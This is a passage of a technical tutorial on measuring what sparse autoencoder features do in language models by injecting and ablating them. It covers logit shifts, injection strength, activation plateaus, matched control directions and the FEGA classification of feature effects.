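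A token's raw logit can rise even when its probability falls. In the first toy context, the injection raises A's logit by 1.2 and B's by 2.2, so A's probability falls from 50% to 27%. Subtracting the average shift of 1.7 gives centred shifts of −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, whose signs match the changes in probability. DLA's centred values are +0.6 for A and −0.6 for B, so DLA gets the direction wrong for both tokens.

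Converting logits to log-probabilities also removes the common shift, by subtracting a term that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the same example, A's log-probability changes by −0.62 and B's by +0.38, so the gap between them is still 1, as it is for the logits. A single token's log-probability is easier to interpret than its logit, but it depends on the logits of all the other tokens.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence summarizes the whole change in one number that is never negative and is zero only if the two predictions are identical. Paulo and colleagues use its average over prompts to measure an intervention's strength, so that they can compare interventions of equal strength. It works well for that and for finding features that have any effect at all, but you can't tell from it what a feature promotes. The first toy injection has a KL divergence of 0.12 from the clean prediction,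 and the value would be the same if A and B traded places. For small shifts, the KL divergence is roughly half the variance of the logit shifts, weighted by the clean probabilities. Doubling a small shift therefore quadruples the divergence, which exaggerates differences between features.

Centred logits are the natural choice for a logit-shift profile, with the KL divergence stored alongside them as a measure of the shift's overall size. Storing so many logits per run can be a problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* instead saves the change $\delta$ in the vector that enters the unembedding, after the final normalisation, and computes $\delta W_U$ when the logit shifts are needed. In GPT-2 Small, this takes about a 65th of the space and loses no information.

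### Adding compared with removing

Ablation removes a feature that is active. On the original stream, the shift is

$$F(h - z_j d_j) - F(h)$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's activation and $d_j$ has the length that goes with it. Injection asks whether the direction is sufficient to move the output in a given context. Ablation asks whether the output needed the feature there.

Removing a feature and injecting it needn't have opposite effects. Suppose that $f$ is active at strength 1 in the toy model and nothing else is in the stream, so $h = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Removing $f$ shifts A by −0.6 and B by 0, because $h_3$ was already below the neuron's threshold. Injecting $f$ at $\alpha = 2$ in the same context raises $h_3$ to 2.4 and shifts B by +2.8. Both results are correct, because $f$ had no effect on B at its original strength in that context, but adding more of it has a large one.

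Redundancy can also make an ablation show no effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time would find that neither mattered. The same can happen in a model if a later unit has a maximum output. Suppose the unit adds $\min(x, 1)$ to a logit and two features each add 1 to $x$. When both are active, the unit still adds 1 to the logit after either one is removed.

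In a related case, called backup, a second component compensates only after the first is removed. McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation between layers.

Mueller recommends both ablating a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is not. In the example with the ceiling, injecting one feature while both are active also has zero effect, because the unit is already at its maximum. The injection reveals the effect only in a context where neither feature is active, which is a good reason to include neutral contexts.

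It isn't clear how often this happens, though there is better evidence for backup than for simultaneous redundant causes. Mueller notes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model, and that causes pushing in the same direction usually add up, so removing one still has a visible effect.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a suggestive result in Qwen3-1.7B. Subtracting 500 units of any one of three features left recipes and repair instructions intact, but subtracting all three together sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. However, the joint push was nearly twice as large as each single push. When a single feature was pushed about as far as the three together, such codes appeared in 1 of 90 outputs, compared with 7 of 72 for the joint push, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. They subtracted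 a fixed amount at every position, whether or not the feature was active there, so this was negative injection rather than ablation.

Removing a group of features at once is a more direct test for redundancy. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports such a test on questions that the model had answered correctly. Removing nine features that were active on nearly all prompts of that task reduced accuracy to 18.4%, while removing random sets with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. This shows that the group matters, but it doesn't show that each of the nine features does.

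Injection shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but the model may never produce that direction by itself in such a context.

### Checking the code

A wrong injection still returns a full list of plausible numbers, so it pays to test the code on cases with known answers.

At $\alpha = 0$, the shift should be zero for every token. This check catches a mismatched baseline. Both passes should run on the same machine with the same settings, since small rounding differences can otherwise look like an effect. The check also succeeds if the edit never runs, so a second test should use a nonzero $\alpha$ and read the stream at the injection site to confirm that it changed by exactly $\alpha d$ at the chosen position and did not change at any other position. The logits at earlier positions should also stay the same, because attention only carries information forwards.

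*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026), an audit of sparse autoencoders, describes a sign error that is easy to repeat. Bal built a tiny network that squeezes 32 artificial features into 8 numbers, then trained dictionaries on those numbers. He made the data himself, so he knew each feature's true direction. For each feature, he found the dictionary direction with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign. This works for matching, because a direction and its exact opposite fit equally well, but his first injection code always pushed in the positive direction, even when the cosine similarity was negative.

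In one of his tests, the match pointed the opposite way. The injection pushed the output below zero, the ReLU at the end of the network clipped it, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. The same thing happens in the toy model when we inject $f$ at $\alpha = -2$ from $(0, 0, 0.5)$. This lowers $h_3$ to −1.1, so the neuron stays off and B's shift is exactly zero, even though the correct sign gives +2.2.

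Bal fixed the code by storing the sign of each match separately and making it a required input to the injection function. He also turned the failure into a permanent test, which checks that the wrong sign gives exactly zero and the right sign gives a positive number. The direction of subtraction also matters when comparing ablation with injection. A positive ablation shift means that removing the feature raised the token's logit, so the feature had been lowering it. Anyone comparing the two shifts has to flip the sign of one.

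**The cause of a zero.** A result of zero can mean that the feature has no effect, or that the experiment never tested it. These are the usual causes:

| Cause | How to tell |
|---|---|
| The edit never ran | The stream at the site is the same in both runs |
| The sign is wrong | The opposite sign gives a shift |
| The push stayed below a threshold | A larger $\alpha$ or another context gives a shift |
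| The effect was already at its ceiling | A context without the feature gives a shift |
| Later layers cancelled the direction | The change is present at the site and fades further on |
| Rounding hid the shift | The shift appears in 32-bit precision |
| The feature wasn't active (ablation only) | $z_j$ is zero |

Rounding can hide small logit shifts. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the clean logit is 20, a shift of 0.05 is rounded to zero.

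Alongside each ablation result, Bal reports how often the feature was active in the test inputs. In a deliberately poor dictionary, 17 of 22 matched directions had an ablation effect of exactly zero because they were never active, so there was nothing to remove. In a later run with stricter settings, which included only closely matched features, 3 of 18 were inactive, so the rate of inactive features means little by itself.

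Fixing the sign error also revealed that the tiny network sometimes stores two features along one line, pointing in opposite directions, and that the dictionary learns a single direction for both. The encoder responds only to the positive side. One true feature had a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with its dictionary direction, ignoring the sign, but the encoder never activated it in 500 samples, so ablation showed no effect. Injection with the correct sign moved that feature's output about 310 times as much as it moved the others on average.

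This audit uses synthetic ground truth and a network far smaller and simpler than a language model. Bal also tried the method on a published dictionary for GPT-2 Small with 83 concepts, each defined by a handful of prompts. Only 7 concepts had a reasonably close match, even with a lower threshold, and one of those 7 matching features was never active when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate. But the coding errors don't depend on the synthetic data, and the same checks work in a model of any size.

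## Choosing the injection strength and the control directions

Injecting the toy feature $f$ gives a different result at each of three strengths. From $h = (0, 0, 0.5)$, an injection of strength $\alpha$ adds $0.6\alpha$ to A's logit and raises $h_3$ to $0.5 + 0.8\alpha$. The neuron activates only when $h_3$ exceeds 1, so B's logit stays at 0 until $\alpha$ exceeds 0.625.

| $\alpha$ | Shift for A | Shift for B | B minus A |
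|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +1.0 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, $f$ makes A more probable, and at $\alpha = 2$ it makes B more probable. At $\alpha = 1$, it shifts both logits equally, so the prediction stays the same and $f$ seems to do nothing. A logit shift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the injection strength. In a real transformer, the shift is hard to predict at intermediate strengths but has a simple form at very small and very large ones.

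### Very weak injection

For small $\alpha$, the rest of the model behaves like a linear function around $h$:

$$F(h + \alpha d) = F(h) + \alpha\, J d + O(\alpha^2)$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial \pi_y / \partial h_i$, with one row per vocabulary token and one column per entry of the stream. (Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, use the same matrix to define which directions influence the output.) Subtracting the clean logits and dividing by $\alpha$ gives the first limit:

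$$\frac{F(h + \alpha d) - F(h)}{\alpha} \;\to\; J d \qquad \text{as } \alpha \to 0$$

This differs from DLA because the derivative is taken through all the later layers. In the toy model, the limit from $(0, 0, 0.5)$ is $(0.6, 0)$, the same as DLA, because the neuron is off. From $(0, 0, 2)$ the neuron is on and adds 2 for each unit of $h_3$, so the limit is $(0.6, 1.6)$. But a derivative can't reveal a threshold further along the line, so in the first context it gives 0 for B, however strongly the neuron would respond at $\alpha = 2$.

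A simple check that an injection is in this linear range is that doubling $\alpha$ should double every logit shift, and changing the sign of $\alpha$ should reverse every shift. Very small injections run into the rounding problem from the previous section, so it's better to compute $Jd$ by automatic differentiation than to keep shrinking $\alpha$.

### Very strong injection

Most current language models normalise the input of each layer but not its output. The other limit follows from that design. At the injected position, the final stream has three parts:

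$$h^{L}(\alpha) = h + \alpha d + R(\alpha)$$

Here $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything the later layers write. It can't grow without bound:

1. Normalisation returns a vector of limited length, however long its input is.
2. An MLP is a continuous function of that vector, so its output has a maximum length.
3. Attention takes a weighted average of vectors computed from normalised inputs, and the weights sum to one, so its output has a maximum length too.
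4. The model has finitely many layers, so the length of $R(\alpha)$ stays below some constant that doesn't depend on $\alpha$.

The final normalisation ignores the overall length of the stream, apart from the tiny $\epsilon$. Dividing the stream by $\alpha$ therefore changes nothing:

$$\mathrm{Norm}\big(h + \alpha d + R(\alpha)\big) = \mathrm{Norm}\!\left(d + \frac{h + R(\alpha)}{\alpha}\right) \to \mathrm{Norm}(d)$$

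Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that when a vector $d$ is added at every position, the logits approach $\mathrm{Norm}(d)\,W_U$ as the injection strength grows, whatever the prompt. For large negative strengths, they approach $\mathrm{Norm}(-d)\,W_U$.

That expression is exactly the normalised DLA of Liu and Deng. If a researcher injects a feature strongly enough, the result will agree with normalised DLA even if the model never uses the feature. The same is true of a random vector, so this agreement can't validate DLA at ordinary strengths.

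The logits approach this limit, while the shifts approach the limit minus the clean logits and so still differ between prompts. The limit applies only when the logits are read at the position of the injection. The stream at a later position doesn't contain $\alpha d$, and the injection affects it only through attention, whose output is bounded. The logits there settle at values that depend on the prompt and needn't resemble DLA.

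If the rest of the final stream has length $r$ and is perpendicular to $d$, the cosine similarity between the whole stream and $d$ is $\alpha / \sqrt{\alpha^2 + r^2}$, which is 0.71 at $\alpha = r$ and 0.95 at $\alpha = 3r$. A very strong injection is therefore one where $\alpha$ is several times $r$, which is measured at the final stream and may be much larger than the length of the stream at the injection site. Even under strong amplification, the "primary" feature in Gemma 2 seems to have left the final stream far from parallel to the feature's decoder direction, since the model wrote "school" and not the token that direction points at.

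A practical test is to inject the feature into several unrelated prompts and compare the resulting logits before subtracting anything. If the logits are nearly the same across prompts, $\alpha$ is too large. The toy model doesn't have this limit because it has no normalisation. Its shifts keep growing by 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B with every unit of $\alpha$.

### Probabilities can peak when logits don't

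Taimeskhanov and colleagues also studied what happens between the limits, using a simplified model with no later layers, where each token's logit is a linear function of $\alpha$. Even in this model, most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as $\alpha$ increases.

The reason is the softmax. If token $y$'s logit has slope $s_y$, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_y = s_y - \sum_k p_k s_k$$

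A token gains probability as long as its slope is above the average slope, weighted by the current probabilities. Raising $\alpha$ shifts probability toward the tokens with the largest slopes, which raises the average. Once the average passes a token's slope, that token starts to lose probability, so only the tokens with the largest slope keep gaining it.

The researchers found the same pattern in real models, using vectors made by subtracting average activations on neutral text from average activations on text about a concept. Across eleven models, most of the concept tokens they plotted peaked in probability, and a few dominated at high strength. A peak in a token's probability is therefore not evidence that the later layers started to treat the feature differently at that point. Checking for such a change requires looking at the centred logits, which are straight lines in the simplified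 model and bend in a real one only because of the later layers and the normalisation.

### Activation plateaus

Injections into real activations often have little effect until they reach a certain size. Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in an Apollo Research update, called this an activation plateau. He ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token texts and, early in the model, rotated the last position's residual stream vector in random directions without changing its length. The KL divergence from the original prediction barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When he started from random vectors instead of real activations, the divergence rose immediately.

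Adding $\alpha d$ at a right angle to $h$ rotates the stream by $\arctan(\alpha / \lVert h \rVert)$, so a 40° rotation takes a large injection, with $\alpha$ about 0.84 times the length of $h$. However, part of the flatness comes from measuring the effect with KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small shift, so its curve starts flat even in a perfectly linear model. This effect doesn't explain the contrast with random starting points, and researchers have since found plateaus with other measures too.

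In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) perturbed layer 2 of six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the straight-line distance between the perturbed and unperturbed streams at the second-to-last layer, and found plateaus. The usual explanation is error correction. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, every active feature causes a little unwanted activity in others, and later layers may have to suppress it. Heimersheim's original update also allowed for a less interesting explanation, that GPT-2 behaves strangely on inputs unlike its usual activations.

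Training seems to produce the plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changes the activation after the first layer from one prompt's to another's, and reports wide regions of nearly constant output with sharp boundaries between them. Untrained models don't have these regions, and the boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models. Moving between two prompts typically crosses one boundary, but hundreds or thousands of individual units switch on or off along the way, so the toy model's single neuron is a poor picture of what ends a plateau in a real model.

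*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that real activations are separated from one another by zones where the model magnifies small differences, while synthetic activations mostly share one region. But the rate of change at the activation didn't distinguish the two kinds. If so, an experimenter can't use the weak-injection limit to work out how far away the next boundary is.

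### Setting a scale

One way to set $\alpha$ is to run the model over a corpus, record $z_j$ wherever the feature is active, and take the median of $z_j \lVert d_j \rVert$. This measures the feature's effect at a strength that the model itself produces. If $f$ in the toy model is usually active at 0.5, then starting from $(0, 0, 0.5)$ it is an A feature, and its effect on B at $\alpha = 2$ comes from the neuron and rarely matters in normal use.

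The drawback is that every feature gets a different strength. If one group of features is typically twice as active as another, its shifts may be about twice as large even if the later layers treat both groups' directions alike. The difference would then come from what happens before the injection site.

Using a fixed share of the stream's length gives all features an equal push. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen needed a similar adjustment because their three models have very different scales. At the layers they steered, the average length was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, so they swept strengths up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. A push of 10 is 29% of the stream's length in Llama but 0.6% in Qwen.

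An average length can be misleading, though. Injecting a vector of length 1,000 at a right angle to a stream of length 1,577 should lengthen the stream by a factor of 1.18, but they measured 1.57. They attribute this to shorter streams in generated text, but they averaged the ratio over prompt positions. A few prompt tokens with very long streams may instead have inflated the 1,577 average. The median length at the positions that will receive the injection would be safer.

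Directions can also respond differently to pushes of the same size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single response threshold for all directions but abandoned it because sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, varied by up to a factor of 70 between directions. One value of $\alpha$ can therefore leave some features on their plateaus while pushing others far beyond theirs.

This is the main argument for sweeping over strengths such as a quarter, a half, one, two and four times the typical activation, and the same strengths with a negative sign. A sweep also gives a summary number, the smallest $\alpha$ at which the shift passes a fixed size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measures plateau width this way, recording the step at which the distance at layer 11 first exceeds 20. Five strengths take five times as many runs as one, so it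 makes sense to sweep a random sample of features first and then choose one or two strengths for the whole dictionary.

For steering, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing $\alpha$ in two steps. The first is to find the largest strength before the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt. The second is to choose, below that ceiling, the strength that brings out the concept most without raising the model's prediction loss beyond a set limit. Only the first step carries over to measurement, because the second requires already knowing what the feature does.

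### Three kinds of control direction

A large shift might be due more to the length of the injected vector than to the feature. To check, researchers inject other vectors of the same length and compare the shifts.

The simplest control is an isotropic random direction, which is equally likely to point anywhere. You can make one by drawing each entry from a normal distribution and scaling the vector to length one. But real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and most of an isotropic vector's length lies along directions the model hardly uses. Almost any direction the model does use will therefore have a larger effect than this control.

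This control can be weak, as the toy model shows if we give it a stream of 100 entries, where 97 are always zero and are never read by any part of the model. At $\alpha = 2$ from $h_3 = 0.5$, a unit vector needs an $h_3$ component above 0.25 to switch the neuron on. Fewer than 1 in 100 isotropic random directions meet this condition, so $f$ looks unusual by comparison. But 37.5% of random directions confined to the three entries in use switch the neuron on.

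A stricter control therefore matches the covariance of real activations, meaning how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. A researcher can make one by collecting activations at the injection site, fitting a normal distribution with their mean and covariance, drawing two vectors from it and scaling their difference to length one. Differences between two real activations serve the same purpose without assuming a normal distribution. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim average 30 such differences between randomly paired texts. They consider this their most stringent baseline because it differs from their concept vectors only in that the pairs have no concept in common.

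The third kind of control is other features from the same dictionary, injected at the same length. These share whatever makes dictionary directions unusual in general, so they are the right comparison for a claim about one particular feature, such as "this feature promotes Arabic more than others do". They can't show whether the dictionary as a whole is special, because the controls come from it too.

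### How feature directions compare with random ones

The choice of control changed the result in one experiment. Heimersheim found that pushing an activation towards another real activation changed GPT-2's output sooner than pushing it towards a random activation with matched covariance. He took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to directions made of features. He also plotted isotropic directions, but the model was so much less sensitive to them that he rejected them as a baseline.

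Daniel Lee (2024), with advice from Heimersheim, then found a flaw in the comparison. The direction from $h$ to a target $x$ is $x - h$, so moving along it also removes part of the original activation. On average, directions that contained $-h$ changed the output more than directions that didn't. When Lee instead used the difference between two vectors unrelated to $h$, the gap between real activations and covariance-matched random ones almost disappeared. Heimersheim has since added a note to his update saying he is less confident in the original result.

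The same problem can affect sparse features. If a decoder direction points partly against the stream, injecting it shrinks what was already there. Matching controls to the feature on cosine similarity with $h$ as well as length therefore helps, as does removing the component along $h$ from both.

Lee then tested dictionary directions at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, on about 2 million tokens, with pushes of up to 101 units. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 units apart on average. He chose features that were not active in the text. Features from all the dictionaries changed the output more than isotropic directions did. The comparison with the covariance-matched control depended on the type of dictionary and on how many features it uses per token. Sparser dictionaries had more influential directions, but Lee points out that these may simply lie closer to the directions in which activations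 vary most. Surprisingly, dictionaries trained to preserve the model's output had less influential features than ordinary ones of similar sparsity.

These are averages over many tokens, which hide where each individual curve leaves its plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid that by asking how two directions combine. They push along a mixture of two directions, with components $x_1$ and $x_2$, and model the response as a function of

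$$w_1 |x_1|^p + w_2 |x_2|^p$$

The weights allow for the model being more sensitive to one direction than the other. If $p = 2$, the model has no special sensitivity to these two directions, and other pairs in the same plane would describe its response equally well. If $p$ is above 2, the plateau extends further along an even mixture than along either pure direction, as we would expect if later layers respond to the pure directions and suppress mixtures of them.

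For concept vectors, such as the average difference between sentences about "he" and "she", $p$ was about 2.3. Random directions and the main axes of variation in the activations both gave about 2. Dictionary directions gave values between these two, but the researchers tested them only in Gemma-2-9B, with the 33 most active features of one dictionary.

The difference is small. If both directions are equally sensitive and $p = 2.3$, the sine of the rotation angle at which an even mixture leaves the plateau is only about 5% larger than for a pure direction. The difference supports the view that some directions have a special status in the model, but it gives little reason to expect a typical sparse feature to stand out from a well-matched control by effect size alone. The tokens the feature promotes may be more informative.

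A similar warning applies to weak injections. Sarkar and Deka scored each feature in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary by a first-order estimate of its influence, and 328 of the 16,384 features passed their cut-off. When they replaced the learned decoder directions with random ones, 225 still passed. The score also depends on when and how strongly the encoder activates each feature, which the replacement left unchanged. They report that some of their pre-registered checks failed, so the exact numbers deserve caution, but the results show how much of a feature's apparent influence can remain without its learned direction.

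### Sweeps and matched controls in generated text

The steering-grid study by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varies the strength of the push and whether it is along a single feature, several features together or a random control direction. They evaluate generated text, not logit shifts. They steer every position, so one odd word can lead to another, and a completion can become incoherent even if each logit shift is modest. The strengths at which their models became incoherent therefore don't transfer to an injection at one position.

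The clearest case of an effect that changes with strength is feature 3997 in Gemma-2-2B. Its activating text suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", as in "As a large language model, I don't…". They swept it on three open-ended questions, with 36 completions at each strength:

| Strength | Contains a disclaimer | Speaks as "we" | Flagged as broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 13.9% |
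| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 13.9% |

At −200 the text was still varied and fluent, but all of it was written in the voice of a collective "we". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe this as one surface form replacing another. The table suggests only a partial replacement, because 61% of the completions at −200 had both the disclaimer and the "we". The feature clearly has a second effect that its label gives no reason to expect, but this effect doesn't fully displace the first until the text becomes repetitive.

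Steering a feature with the same label in Qwen3-1.7B lowered the disclaimer rate in both directions, from 87.5% without steering to 3.1% at −1,000 and 0% at +1,000. At +500 the rate was 34.4%, and the model wrote in a contemplative, philosophical voice instead. But only 12 of the 96 completions at that strength were free of heavy repetition. The standard detector, which looks for looping words and very short outputs, flagged none of the 96.

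A feature's measured effect can also rise and then fall during a sweep because the output breaks down. For another Qwen feature, the rate of philosophical vocabulary dropped to 1.4% at +1,000, where 88.9% of the outputs were broken. The researchers also screened 50 Qwen features for coherent switches, using a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, but inspection showed that its outputs were repetitive junk. They think the screen was uninformative because Qwen's text had already degraded at the strengths that changed its style, so nobody knows how common real switches are.

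Their control experiment tested whether any push of the same size would have the same effect as the three Qwen features from the previous section, which together sometimes turned recipes into templates full of meaningless codes. They drew 50 isotropic directions and chose the strength so that the push changed the stream's length and angle by about as much as the three features did. In both conditions, the cosine similarity between the original and modified streams was 0.64. They later added five sets of three unrelated features, matched on the length of the combined push.

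| Pushed along | Length of push | Completions with codes | Flagged as broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three features | 956 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% |
| 50 random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% |
| Five unrelated sets of three | 942–964 | 0 of 360 | 8.3–54.2% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first two rows are 4.8–18.7% and 0.1–0.5%, so the codes aren't just a result of the strength of the injection. The true gap may be wider, because most of the six random-direction cases were false positives, such as "fiscal year (FY)". For recipes alone, where the codes were most common, the counts are 4 of 12 against 2 of 400.

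The last row matters more than the second because unrelated features are a stricter control than isotropic directions, which are a very weak one. The unrelated features never produced the codes. However, the detector searches for the kind of code that the original three features produced, so it can show only that the unrelated features did a different kind of damage. By the general measure of broken text, all five unrelated sets and the random directions did more damage than the original three features.

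In Gemma, the general measure separated features from random directions only when the features were amplified. Amplifying three features together broke 21 of 36 completions on ordinary tasks, while random pushes of the same length broke 2 of 120. When the researchers reversed the sign, the features broke 1 of 36 and the random directions broke 6 of 120. Testing either sign alone would have missed that the result depends on sign.

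## Combining shifts across contexts and comparing features

Injecting a feature in 20 contexts gives 20 logit shifts. A researcher has to combine these shifts into one logit-shift profile to describe what the feature does in general or to compare it with another feature. The method of combining them matters because a feature can raise a token's logit in one context and lower it in another.

### Centring and scaling the shifts

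The softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so the first step is to subtract each shift's mean over the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_y = \Delta_y - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|} \sum_{k \in \mathcal{V}} \Delta_k$$

Comparing shifts without centring them first can reverse the result. Suppose there are three tokens, and a feature shifts their logits by $(5, 4, 3)$ in one context and $(3, 4, 5)$ in another. These shifts look nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. After centring, they become $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(-1, 0, 1)$, and the cosine is −1, because the feature favours the first token in one context and the third in the other.

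The next choice is whether to divide each shift by its length before averaging. A plain average gives large shifts more weight. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* illustrates this with four shifts that point the same way but have lengths 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 10. The last shift makes up over 99% of the sum, so the average would almost entirely describe that one context.

After normalisation, every context counts equally and the average describes only direction. But a tiny shift may be mostly rounding error, and normalising gives it the same weight as a real effect. It's therefore sensible to discard shifts no larger than the rounding error before normalising, and to store the original lengths separately. The plain average is better for estimating how much a feature changes predictions overall, and the normalised average is better for checking whether it shifts them in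 the same direction across contexts.

### What an average hides

If a feature raises a token's logit by 2 in half the contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average shift is zero, the same as for a feature that does nothing.

In the multiple-choice experiments of *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), intervening on single features had sparse effects in both directions. The paper reports the average absolute change in the answer margin, so positive and negative changes don't cancel. This average was 0.187 for the selected features, about 0.041 more than for randomly chosen active features (bootstrap interval 0.014 to 0.067).

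So most of the 0.187 isn't specific to the selected features. Noise or generic disturbance can only raise an absolute average, so an absolute average needs a control more than a signed average does. It also loses the direction of the effect. Keeping all the shifts avoids both problems, if there is room to store them.

### Storing vectors before the unembedding

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* represents each shift by $\delta$, the change in the vector that enters the unembedding. In Gemma-2-2B, $\delta$ has 2,304 entries, compared with about 256,000 logits. Injecting 16,000 features in 20 contexts produces 320,000 shifts, which take about 3 GB in 32-bit precision when stored as $\delta$ instead of 330 GB when stored as logits.

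Comparing two shifts doesn't require converting them back to logits. Since $\Delta = \delta W_U$, the inner product of the shifts in contexts $a$ and $b$ is

$$\langle \Delta^a, \Delta^b \rangle = \delta^a G\, (\delta^b)^\top, \qquad G = W_U W_U^\top$$

(In the paper, $G$ is $W_U^\top W_U$ because the unembedding matrix there has one row per token, instead of one column per token as here.) $G$ has 2,304 rows and columns, and you only need to compute it once. Multiplying a vector by $G$ takes about 5 million multiplications, compared with 590 million for multiplying it by $W_U$. Lengths and cosines can be calculated from inner products, so $G$ is enough for those too.

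To include the vocabulary centring, subtract the average column $\bar{u}$ of $W_U$ from every column first. This changes the matrix to

$$G_{\text{centred}} = W_U W_U^\top - |\mathcal{V}|\, \bar{u} \bar{u}^\top$$

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* checks the uncentred shortcut against explicit logits for eight features in eight contexts each, and the largest discrepancy was about $9 \times 10^{-8}$. The shortcut doesn't work after Gemma's soft cap because the cap isn't linear. In the same check, capping changed logit shifts by up to 1.44.

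The average of $\delta W_U$ is the average $\delta$ times $W_U$, so one multiplication per feature gives the average shift and the list of tokens the feature promotes. KL divergence can't be computed from $\delta$ alone, since it also depends on the clean logits.

### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

Averaging a feature's logit shifts across contexts loses more information when the shifts are less consistent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measures this consistency with Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), which removes a feature in many contexts where it is active, then classifies the resulting set of logit shifts by its shape.

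The experiments use Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of about 65,000 features trained on the stream after layer 12. There are three types of dictionary:

- ReLU autoencoders, which penalise activity during training.
- TopK autoencoders, which keep only the largest activations.
- Matryoshka Batch TopK autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries, so that a small set of features has to give a usable reconstruction without the rest.

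The researchers studied two groups of features. "Value-like" features relate to stored facts. To find them, the researchers trained a mask to pick out the features needed to change a city's country in the model's answer, while leaving attributes such as its language alone. "Pointer-like" features relate to operations on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier pattern. These had to be active on at least 90% of the examples in a task, and also on most queries within most groups of similar prompts. The four tasks were copying, looking up a label, completing rules about invented categories, and translating single words. (Translation is a mixed case because it also depends on words that the model learned in training.)

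For each feature the researchers kept up to 64 active contexts and recorded the ablation shift in each, with the reconstruction as the baseline. They then computed a concentration score, the average cosine between shifts from different contexts:

$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos(\Delta^a, \Delta^b) = \frac{\lVert S \rVert^2 - n}{n(n-1)}, \qquad S = \sum_a \frac{\Delta^a}{\lVert \Delta^a \rVert}$$

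The second form links the score to the average of the normalised shifts, $S/n$. If all the shifts point the same way, the score is 1 and the average has length 1. With 64 contexts, a score of 0.8 corresponds to an average of length 0.90, and a score of 0 to one of length 0.125. A lower score therefore means that the shifts cancel more when averaged.

A low score has several possible causes. Suppose that all 64 shifts lie along one line, with 48 pointing one way and 16 the other. The score is only 0.24, although a single direction and a sign describe every shift exactly. FEGA therefore runs further tests in a fixed order and assigns the first class that fits:

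1. **Directed ray.** The shifts point in nearly the same direction, with a score of at least 0.80.
2. **Axis.** The shifts lie close to one line, with at least 15% of contexts on each side.
3. **Directional mixture.** The shifts form two to four tight clusters with different directions.
4. **Low-dimensional subspace.** Two, three, four or eight dimensions account for at least 90% of the directional variation.
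5. **Low-dimensional residual.** The shifts have an average direction, and two to four dimensions explain at least 80% of the variation around it.

Features that fail all five tests can still get a looser label. The main one is "unresolved", for shifts spread over many dimensions. If no looser label fits either, the feature's geometry is "undefined". Features with fewer than eight usable contexts get no classification, which excluded 40% of the value-like features in the ReLU dictionary, 59% in TopK and 52% in Matryoshka. The results for the rest are as follows:

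| Class | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed ray | 5 (0.1%) | 14 (1.2%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Axis | 12 (0.2%) | 0 | 2 (0.1%) |
| Directional mixture | 0 | 11 (0.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Low-dimensional, all kinds | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
| Unresolved | 1,860 (24.1%) | 277 (23.7%) | 452 (25.8%) |
| Undefined | 4,760 (61.7%) | 441 (37.8%) | 759 (43.4%) |
| Value-like features classified | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

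The low-dimensional row combines the subspace and residual classes with eight features that got a looser one-dimensional label. Of the 1,417 features in the subspace class, only 27 fit in two dimensions, so a single average direction would also describe most of them poorly.

The three dictionaries and four tasks gave 239 cases of pointer-like features, with some features counted more than once because they qualified in several tasks. The geometry was undefined in 159 cases (67%) and unresolved in 74 (31%). Of the remaining cases, three were directed rays and three were low-dimensional subspaces.

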